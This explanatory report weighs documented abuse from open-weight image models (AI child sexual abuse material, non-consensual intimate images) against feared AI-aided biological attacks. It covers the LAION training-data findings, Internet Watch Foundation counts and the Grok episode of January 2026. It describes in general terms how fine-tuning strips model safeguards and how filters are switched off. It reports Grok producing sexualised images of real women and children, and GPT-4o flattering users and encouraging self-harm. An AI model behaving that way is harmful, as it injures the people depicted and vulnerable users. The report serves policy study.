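# Documented abuse from open image models and feared biological attacks in arguments over releasing AI models

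## What does releasing a model's weights change?

Since 2023, people have used openly released image generators to make child sexual abuse material and sexual images of real people without their consent, and investigators have documented this abuse. No known biological attack has involved help from a language model. Yet arguments against releasing language models have relied mostly on fear of such an attack, and much less on the abuse that has already happened.

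These arguments are about hacking as well as biology. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) reviews the safety policies in which AI companies set out when they will restrict a model. Nearly all of the policies contain triggers for misuse involving offensive hacking and for misuse involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026), a study from Harvard's Belfer Center, treats the first major AI-enabled terror attack as yet to happen and ends with nine predictions about how such a biological, chemical or cyber attack may occur.

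The two harms involve different kinds of model. A language model produces text piece by piece, using patterns it has learned from a very large body of writing about which words tend to follow which. A diffusion model, such as Stable Diffusion, produces pictures or video. It starts from random visual noise and removes the noise in steps until what remains fits the user's description. Some recent models handle both text and images, so releasing a "language model" can also mean releasing an image generator.

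Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) depicts sexually explicit conduct involving children, and AI CSAM is such material made or altered with AI. Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) means sexual images of a real person made or shared without that person's consent; the cases relevant to model release are those in which someone used AI to make the image. In both, the image itself is harmful, whereas text about biology harms nobody until a person acts on it, which also requires materials and equipment. It is difficult to assess how far these material barriers still hold people back, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues), a review of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts.

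### Hosted and open-weight models

A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. In a neural network, the design behind current general-purpose models, each weight sets the strength of a connection between two nodes. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the model's errors on a huge set of examples, so the final weights hold what the model has learned. Developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, by Bengio and colleagues' estimate, but copying its weights costs almost nothing.

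A developer can keep that file on its own servers and let people use the model through a website, or through an API that lets other software send requests. This is called a hosted model. If the developer instead publishes the file, anyone can download, run and alter the model, which is then called an open-weight model. People often call such models "open source", but most developers who publish weights don't release the training data or the training code. Developers can also limit access to vetted researchers, or release a model in stages to progressively larger groups. Zhang puts the critical boundary at the point where the weights become public, because from then on the developer can no longer revoke access or shut the system down.

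That loss of control is permanent. When OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o in April 2025, outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored an earlier version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI published in August 2025. People were downloading it more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and OpenAI had no way to reverse the release. A site like Hugging Face can take a model down, which stops many casual users, but a motivated person can find a copy elsewhere. In a July 2024 report on open weights, the US government's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) gave the example of the French company Mistral AI, which released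 a model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central operator who could remove it. A developer can publish a corrected version of a model, but it reaches only the people who choose to install it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes release as "one-directional" because a developer can release a closed model at any later date but can never undo the release.

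Developers who release a model's weights also lose the ability to monitor how people use it. The provider of a hosted model can log requests, check who its customers are and suspend their accounts. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that it had blocked scientists who used its hosted model, Claude, "in ways that could support biological weapons development", as CBS News reported in *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026). When someone runs an open-weight model on a private computer, the developer has no such records, so it cannot spot a pattern of abuse or trace a particular case to its source. It also cannot ensure that images carry a watermark or other label showing that AI made them, because the user can switch the labelling off. However, even a hosted provider sees little of what customers later do with the answers. And the largest open-weight models, unlike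 small ones that fit on a personal device, need so much computing power that people tend to run them in commercial data centres, where NTIA expected legal tools such as takedown requests to have more effect.

A safeguard is any measure meant to stop a model producing harmful output. Developers can filter the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, or add separate programs that screen inputs and outputs. All of these can fail even on a hosted model. Bengio and colleagues cite an initiative that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models from members of the public, who mostly relied on clever wording. With an open-weight model, the user can leave out the screening programs, which are separate from the weights, and undo the refusals with further training. Researchers have designed training methods meant to resist this, but other researchers have reversed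 those methods with fewer than 100 training examples, according to a November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). Filtering the training data holds up better, since a model cannot easily recover what it never learned. But Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering works best when it removes a whole scientific or technical field, and is much less effective against simpler tendencies such as toxic language.

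This further training, called fine-tuning, means training a finished model on a small dataset to change what it produces. Fine-tuning takes far less money, skill and computing power than building a model, and most of its uses are ordinary, such as adapting models to work in minority languages, draft legal documents or take medical notes. People can save the changes in a small add-on file, often called a LoRA, and share it separately from the model. Others then load it alongside their own copy, so one person's work can alter what thousands of people's models produce. Abusers also fine-tune models. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards, and describe modified open diffusion models as the most common tools for making AI CSAM. Some hosted providers sell fine-tuning as a service, and researchers have stripped safeguards that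 way too, but the altered model stays on the provider's servers. Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident.

Open release has real benefits. Researchers can examine a model's internal workings and check its developer's claims. Smaller companies and poorer countries can build on work they could never have paid for, which adds competition. A hospital or a bank can keep sensitive records on its own machines, and users can decide how a model should behave instead of accepting one company's rules. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter from July, compared open weights to open-source software, which now supports most of the internet. Axios reported in *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) that Google and OpenAI signed the letter but Anthropic did not. In *Our position on open-weights models*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026),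 still called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and denied ever having sought a ban. The dispute is over which models have dangerous capabilities and how to tell before release.

### Marginal risk and uplift

A decision on release should depend on the marginal risk, which is the risk that the release adds beyond what hosted models and existing technology already make possible. Knowing that a model can be used for harm is of little help to a policymaker, because almost any general-purpose tool can be. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an open language model that provides biological information already available on Wikipedia. A reader could have found the same article with a web search, so the model adds no risk there. Its example of a new risk is fine-tuning a model to make non-consensual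 intimate images of a specific person.

Under Kapoor and colleagues' method, an analyst names the threat and the likely attacker, works out how much risk and protection exist without open models, and only then looks for evidence of what open models add. The analyst also considers how easily society could build new defences and states the remaining assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues judged that most earlier studies of misuse had skipped some of these steps.

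The effect of releasing a model's weights depends heavily on what the model is compared with. An open-weight model may have few abilities that hosted models lack and still allow many more uses, because hosted models refuse some requests and their providers monitor use. Under NTIA's demanding test, a risk counts as marginal only if it is greater with open weights than with hosted models, with other technology such as search engines, and with weights that are already public. How far open models lag behind hosted ones also matters. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a July 2026 estimate by the UK government's AI Security Institute that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only four to seven months in hacking ability. On that estimate, a hacking skill that first appears behind a provider's filters is available without them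 within a year.

Judging a model by the risk it adds to existing technology can also mislead, because each release becomes part of the technology against which people judge the next one. Ten releases in a row may each add an acceptable amount of risk but together add more than anyone would have accepted at the start, a problem that Bengio and colleagues raise. NTIA warned against the cruder mistake of treating an unsafe open model as acceptable because other models are equally unsafe.

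Uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with the internet alone, is narrower than marginal risk and easier to measure. In an uplift study, researchers give one group the model and another only internet access, then compare how well they do the same task. Even when uplift is high, releasing a model's weights adds little marginal risk if a similar hosted model would have given the same people the same help. Uplift studies also don't show how many people want to do harm, or whether success at a test task carries over to the real one.

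### Documented and prospective harm

Perset and Aranda (2024) distinguish AI incidents from AI hazards in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, a paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries. An "AI incident" is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to actual harm. Such harm can be injury to health, including psychological injury, or a violation of human rights. An "AI hazard" is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. AI CSAM and NCII of identifiable people count as incidents, and the possibility that a released model helps someone carry out a biological attack counts as a hazard.

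Harm can be documented, meaning it has occurred and left a record of known victims or counted cases, or prospective, meaning people infer it from tests, expert judgement or scenarios. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence on AI risks is uneven. It is now robust for harms from AI-generated media, but for risks that depend on future capabilities, researchers have to work with laboratory studies, modelling and theory.

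The evidence for documented harm is stronger, but a count of cases misses unreported abuse and does not show how many cases would have happened anyway with a hosted model or older software. Prospective harm has no cases to count, so tests are used instead. Existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe", as the machine-learning professor David Krueger told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026, in remarks quoted by Zhang.

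Neither label determines how much a harm should count. Risk depends on both probability and severity, so a harm that has never happened can still outweigh one that happens every day. In a hypothetical comparison, one harm is certain to injure 1,000 people a year, and another has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of injuring a million. Multiplying probability by the number injured gives 1,000 a year for both. But if the 1 in 1,000 estimate is wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the second figure becomes 100 or 10,000, and there are no past cases to correct it with. The multiplication also treats all injuries as alike, which many people would reject when one of them is the sexual abuse of a child. Perset and Aranda also allow that lesser incidents can add up to a serious one.

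The absence of an attack so far is weak evidence in either direction. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) argue in *Beyond the Binary* that nobody should mistake it for proof of safety while models are improving quickly, and that waiting for clear harm could be damaging. Open release strengthens their point because, as NTIA observed, most research examines models that are already public, so evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might appear only after the model can no longer be recalled. But a government that restricts a model over a harm that would never have happened gives up research, competition and privacy for nothing, and may never learn that the restriction was unnecessary.

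## What abuse from open image models has been documented?

Most of the evidence on this abuse comes from a few child protection organisations and one university research group, because the law in the US and the UK forbids almost everyone else from looking at the images. Some searched the places where offenders share material, and others examined the data used to train image generators.

### The Stanford studies of 2023

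The Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied harmful uses of online technology, published two reports on the subject in 2023. It wrote the first, *Generative ML and CSAM*, in June with Thorn, a US nonprofit that develops technology to protect children from sexual abuse. In it, Thiel, Stroebel and Portnoff (2023) described how enthusiasts had improved open image models to produce increasingly realistic adult sexual content, and how offenders had used the same models and techniques to make child sexual abuse material (CSAM). They expected images indistinguishable from photographs to become common very soon.

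Photorealistic computer-generated images still made up less than 1% of the CSAM that Thorn found in a sample of files shared in online communities dedicated to child sexual abuse. Their share had grown consistently since August 2022, when Stable Diffusion's weights became public.

The second report, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023), was published in December. Researchers had assumed that image models produced AI CSAM by combining what they had learned separately from adult pornography and harmless pictures of children. The report examined whether some models had also learned from photographs of real abuse. It studied LAION-5B, a dataset from the German nonprofit LAION. Stable Diffusion was trained on parts of it. The dataset is an index of about 5.8 billion captioned web links to images, not a collection of the images themselves, so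 anyone training a model on it downloads the images from those links.

Thiel's team could not legally open the images to check them, so it relied on hash matching. A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file to identify it. Child protection organisations keep lists of hashes for images that their analysts have confirmed as CSAM, so a computer can check a new file against those lists without anyone viewing it. A cryptographic hash matches only exact copies, because any change to the file produces a different code. A perceptual hash, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, still matches after someone has resized or slightly altered the image.

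Thiel described the procedure to Hendrix (2023) in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*. The team started with the links that LAION's own software had rated most likely to be sexually explicit and submitted them to PhotoDNA, which fetched the images and checked them against known CSAM. The team then sent the matching links to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, whose staff are allowed to view such images. The staff confirmed most cases or sorted them by type, and could reject a false match or record that they could not judge the person's age.

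The team then used the confirmed images to find others. LAION-5B comes with a mathematical representation of what each image shows, so the team could search for entries close to a confirmed image and run those through PhotoDNA too. In one segment of the dataset, 27 initial matches led to 2,773 similar entries, of which 1,954 were still online, according to MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse*. PhotoDNA recognised another 88 among them, but only 43 were distinct images, and some appeared as many as eight times. To find abuse images not yet on any list, the team also used a Thorn program that estimates how likely a picture is to be CSAM, and sent the highest-scoring results to the Canadian analysts.

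The report found 3,226 suspected instances of CSAM, and outside organisations validated 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*. Headlines about thousands of abuse images therefore refer to the suspected total. Other figures have also been published, such as the 1,673 in heise online's *RE-LAION-5B*. Thiel revised the report several times up to April 2024, which may account for some of the variation.

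LAION withdrew the dataset at once and spent eight months cleaning it. LAION (2024) reported comparing every entry with more than 16 million hashes from the Canadian centre and the Internet Watch Foundation, and with further hashes from Thiel. It found 2,236 matches, about 0.00004% of the dataset, including Thiel's 1,008. LAION called this total a strict upper bound, since many of the links were probably dead, and said it refuted claims that there were many thousands of such links.

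However, the bound applies only to images that those organisations already knew about. Thiel described the report's count as "inherently a significant undercount" (reproduced in AI Incident Database, 2023), partly because the hash lists are incomplete. About 30% of the links Thiel's team checked were dead. Thiel told Hendrix that the true number might be two to five times what the team had found, but called this a gut feeling. A link that no longer worked in 2024 gives nobody access to an abuse image now, but it may well have worked when a developer downloaded the data to train a model in 2022.

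The effect of these images on what the models can do is much less certain. They were a few thousand among billions, and the report said that their presence did not necessarily have a drastic influence beyond the models' ability to combine the concepts of children and sexual activity. It concluded that they probably had some influence and highlighted repeated images as a particular concern, because a model is more likely to reproduce an image that appears many times in its training data. If a victim's picture is repeated, the model could generate children who resemble them. But removing every abuse image from a dataset would not remove the ability to make AI CSAM if the model still learned from adult pornography and photographs of children.

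Stable Diffusion 1.5, released in 2022, was trained on all of these. The report recommended that developers and hosting sites retire models based on it that lacked added safety measures, and stop distributing them where feasible. Thiel estimated that there were probably thousands of such models, many adjusted to produce explicit content. Stability AI, the company most closely associated with Stable Diffusion, replied that another company, Runway, had released version 1.5, and that its own models used a filtered part of the dataset. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reported that the original version remained easily accessible until Runway removed it from Hugging Face in August 2024. Three months later, a case study by Thorn (2024) stated that people were still generating abuse material with it.

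Thiel could do this study only because LAION had published its data. Thiel suspected that other image generators had the same problem to varying degrees. *Top AI image generators are getting trained on thousands of illegal pictures* (O'Brien and Hadero, 2023) reports that OpenAI said it did not use LAION's data, but outsiders had no comparable way to examine the datasets behind hosted models. Evidence of this kind will therefore tend to show the faults of open projects first, even if closed ones share them.

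### What the Internet Watch Foundation found

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British nonprofit that finds CSAM online and works to have it removed. Its analysts have legal permission to view the material, which makes its counts the most direct evidence of what offenders have produced. Its first report on AI imagery, *How AI is being abused to create child sexual abuse imagery* (2023), studied a single forum on the dark web, the part of the internet reachable only with software that hides users' identities. Users posted 20,254 AI-generated images there in one month.

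IWF staff selected the 11,108 images that seemed most likely to be criminal. Twelve analysts spent a combined 87.5 hours assessing them, or about 28 seconds per image, and judged 2,978 to be illegal in the UK. Of these, 2,562 were realistic enough to fall under the law on photographs of children, and the other 416 fell under a separate law on drawings, cartoons and similar images. IWF reported in *Threat of AI-generated content signals need for new EU child sexual abuse* that 564 of the realistic images belonged to Category A, which includes rape and sadistic abuse and is the most severe of three categories in UK sentencing guidance.

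The illegal images made up 27% of those the analysts assessed, but 15% of the 20,000 posted. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025), a review of the harms, mistakenly applies the 27% to all 20,000, which nearly doubles the number of criminal images.

The IWF went back to the forum for its July 2024 report and found more than 3,500 new criminal images. Analysts considered 90% of them realistic enough to fall under the law on photographs, up from 86% the year before. They also recorded the first fully synthetic abuse videos, which flickered and moved too unnaturally to be mistaken for real footage. The AI videos they had seen before then were mostly adult pornography with a known victim's face added.

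According to IWF's *Harm without limits* (March 2026), analysts assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos in 2025 as showing realistic child sexual abuse. The number of videos rose from 13 in 2024 to 3,443 in 2025. Analysts placed 65% of these videos in Category A, compared with 43% of non-AI criminal videos. Girls appeared in 97% of the images in which analysts recorded the child's sex.

The IWF reports that videos rose by 26,385%, a figure that is so large mostly because there were so few in 2024. The overall total seems to have grown much more slowly. The IWF's *AI-generated child sexual abuse* reports that 6,945 items, or 98% of the AI imagery it saw in 2024, showed girls, which implies a total of about 7,100. If analysts counted the same way in both years, the total grew by about 13% in 2025, while the number of still images fell by roughly a third.

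The IWF concludes that offenders use AI to create more extreme material than they could otherwise obtain, and comments in offenders' discussions support this. But analysts may have found the AI videos on different kinds of site than the other videos, which would account for part of the gap in severity between 65% and 43%.

Analysts have also found models for producing the images. One dark web forum they examined in December 2025 offered 202 models for download, including add-on files made to reproduce the likenesses of identified abuse victims, child actors, influencers and young athletes. Each file can produce an unlimited number of new images, so a count of images understates what people distribute when they share one.

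### Models of real adults

No organisation has a comparable role in finding sexual images of adults. Such images are legal to view in most places, and nobody can tell from a picture alone whether the person in it consented. Researchers have instead counted the tools for making these images and asked people about their experiences.

Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, searched the public listings of two large model-sharing sites for image models altered to depict a particular person. They found almost 35,000, most of them add-ons to existing models, which users had downloaded nearly 15 million times since November 2022. Of these, 96% depicted women. The targets ranged from world-famous celebrities to people with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

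These figures measure how easily people could get the tools, not how many images they made or how many of those were sexual. Many listings indicated that the model was for intimate images, but some users will have wanted a celebrity in an ordinary scene, and one person can download the same file several times. On the other hand, a single download is enough to make thousands of images, and the study could not count files that people exchanged privately.

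The best source on the number of victims is *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (Umbach et al., 2024), a survey of more than 16,000 adults in ten countries. Among respondents, 2.2% said someone had targeted them with fake sexual imagery, and 1.8% admitted to making, sharing or threatening to share it. Even these small percentages amount to millions of people across the ten countries. The survey leaves out the many victims who never find out that an image exists. It also covers fakes made with any technology, including face-swapping programs older than Stable Diffusion.

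The models' training data also included some intimate images. Thiel's study found many in LAION-5B, such as nude selfies, that had apparently reached the internet without the consent of the people in them. Thiel considered this a separate problem from the CSAM, partly because laws on such pictures vary more between countries.

### What the counts cannot show

A count of abuse images depends heavily on where analysts look. In 2023, the IWF acted on 51 reports of AI CSAM. That figure excludes its dark web study, in which it found 2,978 criminal images on one forum in one month. A report refers to a web address and may contain one image or hundreds. Ó Ciardha and colleagues note that the number of actionable reports rose by 380% in 2024. The increase could reflect more material, more public awareness or more searching by analysts.

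Much of the material is also out of the IWF's reach. It may search publicly accessible parts of the internet, including the dark web, but not encrypted chats, file-sharing between individuals or most sites behind a payment barrier. Nobody else sees images that a person makes on a private computer and never shares, unless police seize the computer. No existing method can estimate how much of the abuse is private use of this kind.

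Analysts also miss some of the AI-generated images they review. The IWF labels an item as AI-generated only if its source or metadata indicates it, because the best fakes now look the same as photographs. As quality improves, more AI images will be counted as ordinary CSAM, so the official count of AI images could fall while the true number rises. IWF analysts say they can sometimes tell that an image is synthetic only because they recognise the victim and know the scene never took place.

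All of these problems make the counts too low, but AI material is still a small share of CSAM. The IWF said so in 2023, when it compared the few AI reports with the more than 255,000 webpages of CSAM it had dealt with the year before, and again in 2026. Someone who wanted to reduce the total amount of CSAM online would not begin with image generators. But the small share does not settle how much AI material matters, because the rest consists of photographs and films that already exist, while AI creates new victims and new images of past victims.

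The largest figures come from the United States and are the easiest to misread. Technology companies there must report apparent CSAM on their services to the CyberTipline, run by the nonprofit National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). In 2023, 4,700 of about 36 million reports involved AI, or about one in 7,700, according to *Generative AI*, a study of the threat to children. NCMEC's figure for reports involving AI in 2024 was 67,000.

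These totals mix several kinds of conduct. A report may concern a finished image, a request that a hosted model refused, a sexual conversation with a chatbot or an attempt to blackmail a child with a fake picture. Some companies mark AI involvement only when they are confident or when their own service made the image, and others rarely mark it. Ó Ciardha and colleagues point out that caution can be reasonable, since wrongly labelling a photograph as AI-generated could delay help for a child in danger.

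In 2025 the total passed one million. Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that the great majority of these reports came from Amazon, which had screened data it was collecting to train AI models and found matches with known CSAM. Amazon detected these existing images with the same hash matching that Thiel had used on LAION-5B, and said it had removed them before training. The reports are evidence of how much CSAM remains on the open web and of how much a developer can find by screening its data. It would be wrong to present the rise from 67,000 to more than a million as growth in AI-generated abuse.

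### Harm to the people in the images

The IWF's 2024 report describes a girl it calls Olivia. Someone she trusted sexually abused her from age three until she was eight, and photographs of the abuse have circulated online ever since. Olivia is now in her twenties. Offenders have used the photographs to make free, downloadable add-on files that generate new images of her as a child. Analysts have seen AI images of known victims that show worse abuse than the original photographs.

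Survivors had described the harm of circulating images well before this technology existed. In a 2017 survey of survivors by the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, nearly 70% feared being recognised by someone who had seen the images, and 30% had already been recognised. About two-thirds named the endless circulation of the images as a central source of trauma. AI adds to the images in circulation, so police can never finish cataloguing them. A survivor known as Megan told The Guardian in 2024 that altered images might make it look as though she had enjoyed the abuse.

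Ó Ciardha and colleagues say it is not yet clear whether AI CSAM causes a distinct pattern of trauma, because researchers have had little time to study it. But they consider it almost certain that the established harms, including post-traumatic stress, shame and self-blame, persist when someone multiplies or alters existing images.

Children who have never been sexually abused can become victims when someone turns ordinary photographs of them into sexual images. In a Spanish case that became public in 2023, 20 girls aged 11 to 17 came forward after someone used an app to make them appear naked in photographs, and investigators identified 11 boys as having made or shared the images. In South Korea in 2024, organised groups spread thousands of such fakes of people from more than 200 schools, universities and military units. Teenagers and people in their twenties made up 92% of the victims,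 and more than 80% of those arrested were teenagers.

A study by UNICEF, the child protection network ECPAT and Interpol suggests that such cases are common. It estimated that at least 1.2 million children across 11 countries had their images turned into sexual deepfakes in the previous year. In the worst-affected countries, that was one child in 25, or about one per classroom. The total must be a projection from survey answers, and it depends on children knowing what happened to their pictures.

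Some offenders use fake images to extort money or real sexual pictures from children. Thorn and NCMEC examined reports of financial extortion in 2024 and found that 11% of those with identifiable tactics involved threats with fabricated sexual images of the child. Victims of sexual extortion commonly suffer anxiety and suicidal thoughts, and researchers have linked suicides to it.

It is often unclear which model was used in a particular case. Many of the schoolchildren involved used an app or a website and may not have known what software it ran on. Thiel told Hendrix of at least five incidents in late 2023 in which images of school pupils appeared to come from models derived from Stable Diffusion. The evidence that real children were harmed in these cases is much stronger than the evidence of which software was used.

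### Police work and the risk of further abuse

AI images can also harm children who do not appear in them. When police find a new abuse image, they try to identify the child, who may still be living with the abuser. A realistic AI image can send investigators looking for a child who does not exist. Worse, police may mistake a real photograph for a fake and leave a child in danger. Editing a real image with AI can also erase background details that would have helped locate the victim.

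There is good reason to expect these problems, but they have hardly been measured. Ó Ciardha and colleagues cite warnings from police and child protection organisations but don't estimate how many hours or cases have been lost. The IWF similarly describes a risk that AI material will overwhelm reporting systems. AI images are still a small share of the total, so the delay so far may be modest, but it would grow as more images became indistinguishable from photographs.

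The most disputed question about the effects of AI CSAM is whether it makes people more likely to abuse children in person. One side argues that material made without a real child could prevent abuse by giving people with a sexual interest in children an outlet. The philosophers Moen and Sterri explored this possibility in 2018, before current image generators existed. Studies of whole populations offer some support. For example, a 2011 study by Diamond and colleagues found that wider access to pornography, including CSAM, may be associated with lower rates of sexual offending. But such studies compare periods or places that differ in many other ways, so something else may explain the lower rates.

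Surveys of offenders suggest the opposite. The Finnish group Protect Children questioned people who were searching for CSAM on the dark web. Of 5,171 respondents, 44% said that viewing it had made them think about seeking contact with a child, and 37% said they had sought contact. In a related study of 1,546 people, published in 2022, those who viewed CSAM more often, or viewed more extreme material, were more likely to have sought contact. The IWF says these results show a clear link between viewing and further offending.

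These survey results do not show whether viewing CSAM makes people more likely to abuse children. People who already want to abuse a child may view more CSAM, and people who answered the anonymous questionnaire may differ from those who ignored it. Respondents were describing CSAM in general, and most of the answers date from before realistic AI images were available. Any effect of AI material could be stronger, since users can tailor it to their own fantasies, or weaker, if some use it as a substitute.

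Ó Ciardha and colleagues conclude that the risks of AI CSAM appear to far outweigh any speculative benefit, and that anyone who calls it harmless needs to produce extraordinary evidence. They leave open whether strictly controlled synthetic material that neither depicts real children nor draws on images of them might help some people avoid offending. Existing models would not meet that condition, because many of the files that offenders share are made to depict real children, and Stable Diffusion 1.5 was trained on a dataset that contained photographs of real children being abused.

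## How much of that abuse depends on open release?

Sexual fakes of real people are older than open image generators. Skilled Photoshop users made them by hand, and from 2017 more people had access to face-swapping programs and to apps that make a clothed person look naked. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for such fakes, held 43,000 sexual videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. Openly released diffusion models may still explain why so many more people could take part in the abuse after 2022. Ó Ciardha and colleagues describe the arrival of these models as a significant step-change because people without technical skills could misuse them too.

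### Two image generators released in 2022

Two image generators released four months apart provide the closest thing to a natural comparison. OpenAI released DALL-E 2 in April 2022 as a hosted model. The company had filtered sexual images out of the training data. It blocked requests that were explicit or named celebrities, screened the finished images, and required users to register so that it could suspend them.

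Stability AI released Stable Diffusion with open weights in August 2022. Its licence banned harmful uses, and it included a filter for sexual images, but users could switch the filter off, and nobody could enforce the licence against someone running the model at home. The weights were only 4.2 gigabytes, and the model ran on graphics cards that were already several years old. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reported that by September people had published versions without the filter and were sharing pornographic images, some of real people, on 4chan and Reddit.

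Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) report in *Video Deepfake Abuse* that they know of no case in which people used DALL-E 2 on a large scale to make intimate images of particular individuals, although researchers later got some sexual content past its filters. Altered versions of Stable Diffusion, however, became effective tools for making such images. At first people mostly made images of celebrities, but from September 2022 new software let users adapt the model to depict anyone they had a few ordinary photographs of. Kamachee and colleagues conclude that most of the harm came from a small number of models that had open weights, weak safeguards and pornography in their training data.

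DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion differed in all three respects, so comparing them can't show how much each contributed. If OpenAI had published DALL-E 2's weights, users would still have had a model trained on little pornography. If Stability AI had kept Stable Diffusion on its own servers without filters, people could have misused it from the first day. The evidence is also uneven, because people who used Stable Diffusion shared their methods and altered models in public, while only OpenAI could see most of what its customers asked for.

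### Which models people use for sexual videos

Kamachee and colleagues also looked for the same pattern in video. On Hugging Face they found ten families of open video models with more than 10,000 downloads in the month before 8 October 2025. They looked at over 50 websites, apps and chat groups where people share AI videos, but most offered no way to count results. They chose six Reddit forums (three general and three sexual), the model-sharing site Civitai, and another site that archives Civitai's models to get around its moderation. They searched each site for the name of every model family and used the sites' filters to separate sexual results from ordinary ones.

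Two model families made up about 86% of the results on the sexual Reddit forums. A single family accounted for 62% of the sexual models on Civitai and its archive. It also accounted for 94% of the sexual videos on Civitai and 91% of the ordinary ones, so its lead in sexual videos mostly reflects its general popularity. The Reddit results are better evidence that some models attract sexual use in particular, since the same family had 40% of the results on the sexual forums and only 16% on the general ones.

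The counts cover sexual content of every kind, including legal images of invented adults. Searching for non-consensual images would have raised legal and ethical problems, so Kamachee and colleagues assumed that people use the same models for abuse as for sexual content in general. They acknowledge that cartoons weaken this assumption, though their impression was that people did not use any of the ten families mainly for cartoons. A person who wants to sexualise a classmate may still choose a different tool from a hobbyist who makes fantasy pornography.

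Because all ten model families were open, the results can't show what share of sexual videos comes from open models. For comparison, the researchers ran the same Reddit searches for Grok Imagine, a hosted generator whose developer, xAI, had deliberately allowed sexual content. It accounted for 12.7% of the sexual discussions in November 2025.

The timing also suggests that open models mattered for CSAM. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* notes that many more open video models became available in 2025, the year IWF's count of AI videos jumped, though part of the jump may reflect where its analysts looked.

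Offenders' own comments fit this explanation. In a dark web discussion that the IWF quoted in March 2026, one offender praised a model as "uncensored" and looked forward to fine-tuned versions. Offenders also have a reason to run models on their own computers, since a hosted provider could identify them. However, people who use dark web forums take unusual care to hide their identities, and a teenager using an app may not think about being traced.

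### The Grok images of January 2026

Around the start of 2026, a hosted model called Grok produced more sexual images than any earlier collection of deepfakes contained. Grok is a chatbot from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which also owns the social network X. Users can ask Grok's public account on X to alter a photograph. In late December 2025, people began asking it to undress women and children in photographs, or to put them in bikinis and sexual positions, and it posted the results publicly. Interest rose sharply on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. From then until 8 January, the account posted more than 4.4 million images, compared with about 312,000 in the previous nine days.

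Conger and colleagues examined 525,000 of these images with two AI models, one to find women and the other to judge whether an image was sexual, and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of Grok's posts, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, took a random sample of 20,000 images from an 11-day period and classed 65% as sexualised, which would be about three million of the 4.6 million images Grok made in that time. A third study, by the research group AI Forensics, examined 50,000 posts mentioning Grok and found people in "minimal attire" in 53% of the images, Computer Weekly reported.

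CCDH also found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample, from which it estimated a total of more than 23,000. With so few images in the sample, chance alone could put the true total between about 19,000 and 28,000. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) describes the 23,000 as CSAM, but CCDH's definition of a sexualised image included people in swimwear and is broader than the legal definition of CSAM. For the same reason, the figure isn't comparable with the IWF's counts.

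The adult figures also depend heavily on the definition. Kamachee and colleagues cite a count of 7,751 sexualised images an hour at the peak, but CCDH's three million works out at an average of about 11,400 an hour. An average can't exceed the peak, so the analysts must have used different standards or different data. None of the analysts established how many of the people shown had agreed to the image. If only one in twenty images in the lowest estimate showed a real person who had not consented, that would still be 90,000 images in nine days.

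X responded on 8 January by limiting image-making on the platform to paying users, which greatly reduced the number of images. The following week it announced that nobody could ask Grok's account for pictures of real people in revealing clothing, and declared "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity. IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026) describes a narrower promise, to stop "undressing" real people in places where this is illegal. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then ignored most requests for bikinis but still produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The limits did not apply to Grok's separate app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reports that Reuters found Grok still producing sexualised images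 of people even when users said the subjects had not consented.

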